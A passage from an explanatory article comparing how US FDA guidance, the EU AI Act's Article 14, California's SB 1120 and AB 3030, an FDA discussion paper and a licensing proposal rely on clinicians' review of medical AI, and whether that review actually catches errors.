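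Cooley is right about the citation, but the FDA could easily have found better evidence. Radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment often followed wrong suggestions, and breast-screening readers missed more cancers when an AI had missed them first. But these were not emergencies, so if automation bias is a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions, it is also a reason to worry about much of the software the guidance exempts.

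### From being able to review to reviewing

In an invented example, a program makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. Doctors open the explanation in one case out of ten, and when they do, they catch half of the errors. Leaving aside errors they would have noticed anyway, they catch 25 and miss 475. If they opened every explanation and still caught half of the errors, they would catch 250. The program meets the fourth criterion equally well in both cases, because the software and its labelling are the same.

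Even doctors who read the explanation may not benefit from it. In Jabbour's first experiment, clinicians saw which parts of an image had influenced a biased AI, but this did not undo the harm from its advice. The FDA asks for fuller explanations, including the results of validation studies. These would help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but a doctor who knows that a program is right 95% of the time still has to work out whether it is wrong about the current patient.

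There is a good case for some exemption. The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug interactions, reminders about cancer screening, and programs that match a diagnosis to published guidelines. Requiring permission for each of these would be slow and expensive, and might deprive doctors of useful warnings. Congress also let the government revoke the exemption for particular software, after giving notice and taking comments, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

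But the government can use that power only after it learns of the danger, and companies outside the device rules don't have to report injuries to the FDA as device makers do. As a modest improvement, developers could plant errors in the usability tests that the FDA already mentions, as a hospital might in routine care, and count both the errors doctors caught and their mistaken overrides.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

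According to *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include most clinical AI. Under Article 14, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A missed tumour is a risk to health, while discrimination can violate a patient's rights even when it causes no medical error. The article applies the same requirements to both and doesn't specify which kind of oversight suits which risk.

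The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
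- interrupt or stop it.

Unlike many medical laws, the Act explicitly mentions automation bias. But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it, and awareness may not protect them. In the trial that Amoei and colleagues report, planted errors misled even the trained physicians.

Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This comes close to the four conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set for effective review, but it doesn't mention time. A regulator could treat time as part of "support", but a hospital could also read the sentence as a duty to run a training course. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations under the Act.

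Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a human in the loop. The overseer must be able to override an output, but doesn't have to approve each one before it takes effect. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biological features. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have required similar case-by-case review in medicine, but did not. A hospital could probably use an autonomous AI to clear normal chest X-rays if trained radiologists monitored the system and could stop it.

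The word "effectively" is the closest Article 14 comes to requiring evidence that oversight works. Its practical meaning will depend largely on technical standards, because a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The standard on oversight could require companies to measure how many planted errors reviewers catch, or only to supply a stop button and a training manual.

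The Act requires the developer of a medical AI to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve appropriate accuracy even when a person oversees the system. The American exemption instead lets the doctor's ability to check the software replace the FDA's scrutiny.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. In June 2026 Dennstädt and colleagues were still telling hospitals to prepare for the earlier August deadline. According to the European Parliament, the rules will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes sorting patients in emergency care.

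Medical devices almost lost these duties. During the negotiations, the Parliament supported moving the devices to another part of the Act, where most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the few articles that do apply there, which don't include Article 14. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by the campaign group Health Action International, objected that such devices would keep the label "high-risk" without any meaningful high-risk obligations. Supporters of the move wanted a single set of requirements within medical device law instead of two overlapping ones.

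The national governments' position won, so both laws will apply, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The association is somewhat disappointed and now hopes a revision of device law will change the outcome. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that the European Commission had already proposed, in December 2025, to make device law the main framework for medical AI. Article 14's role in medicine could therefore change again before the article takes effect.

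### Who may refuse to pay for care in California

Insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, and some use AI to do so. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

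Physician review of insurers' denials can protect patients' health, not only their right to a fair procedure, because a wrong denial can damage someone's health and a physician can reverse it. Mistaken overrides are also less harmful here than in diagnosis, because they usually mean the insurer pays for unnecessary care.

Suppose an insurer's AI proposes 1,000 denials, and 150 of those patients need the treatment. A physician approves treatment for 60 of the 150, but also for 85 of the 850 who don't need it. Wrong decisions rise from 150 to 175. Yet 60 patients get care they need, and the insurer bears most of the cost of the other 85 approvals. Some unnecessary treatments are dangerous, and higher costs can raise premiums, but review could still easily improve patients' health here even if it made decisions less accurate overall.

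The law also protects fairness in ways that don't depend on health. It forbids discrimination and bars the AI from basing its determination solely on data about a group. A patient might be denied a scan on the grounds that people like her rarely benefit from one. Even if that is true and the denial is correct, she can reasonably object if nobody considered her own case. A physician who considers it and reaches the same conclusion answers that objection, even though her treatment is no different.

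So SB 1120 serves both purposes, and both require the physician to actually review the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that over two months of 2022, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims picked out by a fairly simple program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Doctors who work at that speed can't catch many wrong denials or consider anyone's circumstances, so they can only sign the denials.

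An insurer would find a 1.2-second review hard to defend under SB 1120, because nobody can consider a medical history in that time. The law is more demanding on this point than California's AB 3030, passed the same year, which exempts AI-written messages from a notice requirement once a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" them. But neither law sets a minimum review time, and under SB 1120 the physician may work for the company that saves money when care is denied. Insurers must periodically review how well the AI performs and let regulators inspect it, but they don't have to measure how well their physicians correct it.

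California could use its independent medical reviews, in which outside experts reconsider a denial at the patient's request, to test whether physicians' oversight of an insurer's AI improves patients' health. The state could send the experts a random sample of the denials that the AI had proposed, including ones that the insurer's physicians had reversed. If the experts disagreed with the physicians' final decisions as often as with the AI's proposals, the physicians would be adding little to patients' health, even if they made the procedure fairer.

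It is less clear whether an AI may approve a request alone. The ban covers only denials, delays and modifications, which suggests that an AI may. But the next sentence allows only a person to make a "determination of medical necessity", and an approval could count as one. If the purpose is to protect patients from wrongful refusals, there is little reason to make them wait for a physician to confirm an approval.

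### Grading the AI by what it does

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. On the page introducing it, the agency says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether the ideas fit within the agency's existing legal powers.

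The paper grades each function of a device in two ways. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the first as a four-level scale of how active the AI is. At the lowest level, the AI gives information, such as a risk score for heart disease, without pushing anyone towards a particular action. At the second, it directs someone to act, for example by strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care. At the third, it acts under a professional's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts autonomously.

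The second scale measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. An AI that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would rank lower than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own. A device that ranked higher on either scale would need more evidence.

In this scheme, a clinician's involvement changes a device's grade but doesn't exempt it from grading. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA would not treat an answer as less directive just because it included "talk to your doctor." The FDA is also considering a higher risk grade when users can't check an output for themselves, as with many measurements.

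For testing, the agency borrows from the way that medicine assesses people. FDA officials call this competency assessment. A device would first take something like an examination, with up to ten elements. These include recognising emergencies, staying within its intended role, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. It would then have to show that it works in clinical conditions. Innolitics lists five ways to do this, in rising order of rigour:

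- running it on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care with its outputs hidden
- having actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its work on real cases
- conducting a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

The FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" when a question has no single right answer. That is a fair standard for an AI meant to replace an ordinary consultation, but it would be too low for patients who would otherwise see a specialist and perhaps too high for those who would otherwise see nobody.

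The scale of activity places supervised action below autonomous action on the untested assumption that supervision always reduces risk. But once an AI is accurate enough, a supervisor can add more errors than they remove. Supervision might still prevent the worst errors or keep an AI within its intended role, but the FDA would need evidence to know that.

Its own proposals could supply some, through a removal test carried out before the device went on sale. Running the AI with its outputs hidden would show how often the AI alone is wrong. If supervising clinicians then reviewed the same outputs, their final decisions would show how many errors they removed and how many they added.

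The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the examination periodically, have clinicians check samples of the AI's work, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, welcomes this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the software, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

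Both points are true, but monitoring finds those failures only after they reach patients, which is a reason for temporary review. A clinician could check every case until the AI had a track record with real patients, as in the first stage of Utah's pilots, and the company could then move to checking samples. The case for full review would weaken as evidence built up and strengthen again if an update changed the AI.

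Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't say which AI functions count as devices, how much evidence each grade would require, or how the grades relate to its existing device classes. Formal policy could be months or years away. The question of which functions count as devices matters a great deal for decision support, because the new scales would not apply to software that meets the four criteria.

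Neither scale deals with accountability. An AI could pass every examination and rank low on both, and an injured patient might still have nobody to demand an explanation from. A product safety regulator can sensibly leave accountability out, so long as another law covers it.

### A licence for AI

A proposal in *JAMA* in May 2026 would go further and create a licensing system for clinical AI similar to the one for doctors. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made the proposal and also co-wrote the later case for autonomous AI. They consider the FDA's framework for drugs and devices "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems", according to Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026). Innolitics reports that the FDA's discussion paper cites their proposal.

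The analogy is attractive because a medical licence serves safety and legitimacy by separate means. Examinations and supervised training test whether a doctor is competent. A licensing board takes patients' complaints and can restrict or revoke the licence of a doctor who proves unfit. A licensed doctor doesn't need someone else to approve each decision. A licence for AI could work similarly, with safety tests and a named company that is accountable for the results.

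One objection is that passing an examination is weaker evidence of competence in an AI than in a person. A person who passes medical finals almost certainly has a great deal of common sense that the finals don't test. An AI can excel on the questions and then fail at something no examiner thought to ask. It may also have seen the questions during training, a problem that the FDA raises about public benchmarks, according to Innolitics. Testing on real cases would help more than a longer examination.

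Another difficulty is that a flaw in a widely used AI can harm patients in hundreds of clinics on the same day, whereas a doctor with a dangerous habit harms only their own patients. Suspending the AI's licence would stop the harm but leave all those clinics without the service at once. An update can also change a licensed AI slightly overnight, so the licence would have to cover a particular version or require retesting after significant changes.

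Discipline also works differently because software, unlike a doctor, has no career or reputation to lose. A licence would have to expose the company to fines, liability or the loss of a market. Otherwise, patients could complain to a board, but nobody would have a reason to change anything.

It is unclear who would grant the licence. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a company might need approval from both or look for the most lenient state. In Utah, the state's innovation office and its medical board have already disagreed about the same AI. Many doctors would object to any licence that let an AI practise alone, since American Medical Association policy puts tools for diagnosis and prescribing under the treating physician's direction.

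The first two objections apply to any scheme for approving autonomous AI, and they favour narrow permissions over a general licence to practise. A licence to renew a fixed list of drugs would be easier to test and to withdraw. It would also resemble Utah's waivers or the FDA's clearance of UpDoc, so licensing an AI may differ less in practice from regulating it as a device than the word "licence" suggests. The objection about discipline is a reason to settle liability before granting any licence.

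### The rules compared

None of the four laws in the table requires evidence that a clinician's review reduces errors. Only the American exemption and AB 3030 relax another safeguard because a clinician is present, and these two also require the least of the reviewer.

| Rule | Stated or apparent purpose | Evidence that review works | Time, training and authority | Safeguard relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
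| US exemption for decision support | Safety | None, though some developers may need usability tests | Assumes enough time and training | FDA device regulation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from August 2028 for medical devices) | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Oversight must be effective, but no measure yet | Requires training, authority and support, but doesn't mention time | None |
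| California's SB 1120 | Health and fair procedure | Insurers review the AI's performance, not the physicians' | Requires competence and gives authority, but sets no minimum time | None |
| California's AB 3030 | Informing patients | None | Requires only a licence or certificate | AI notice and instructions for reaching a human |
| FDA discussion paper (not policy) | Safety | Would test the AI, and assumes that supervision lowers risk | Left open | Possibly some evidence, because supervised functions get a lower risk grade |
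| Licensing proposal (not law) | Safe and accountable AI | Would assess the AI itself | Depends on the terms of the licence | Depends on the terms of the licence |
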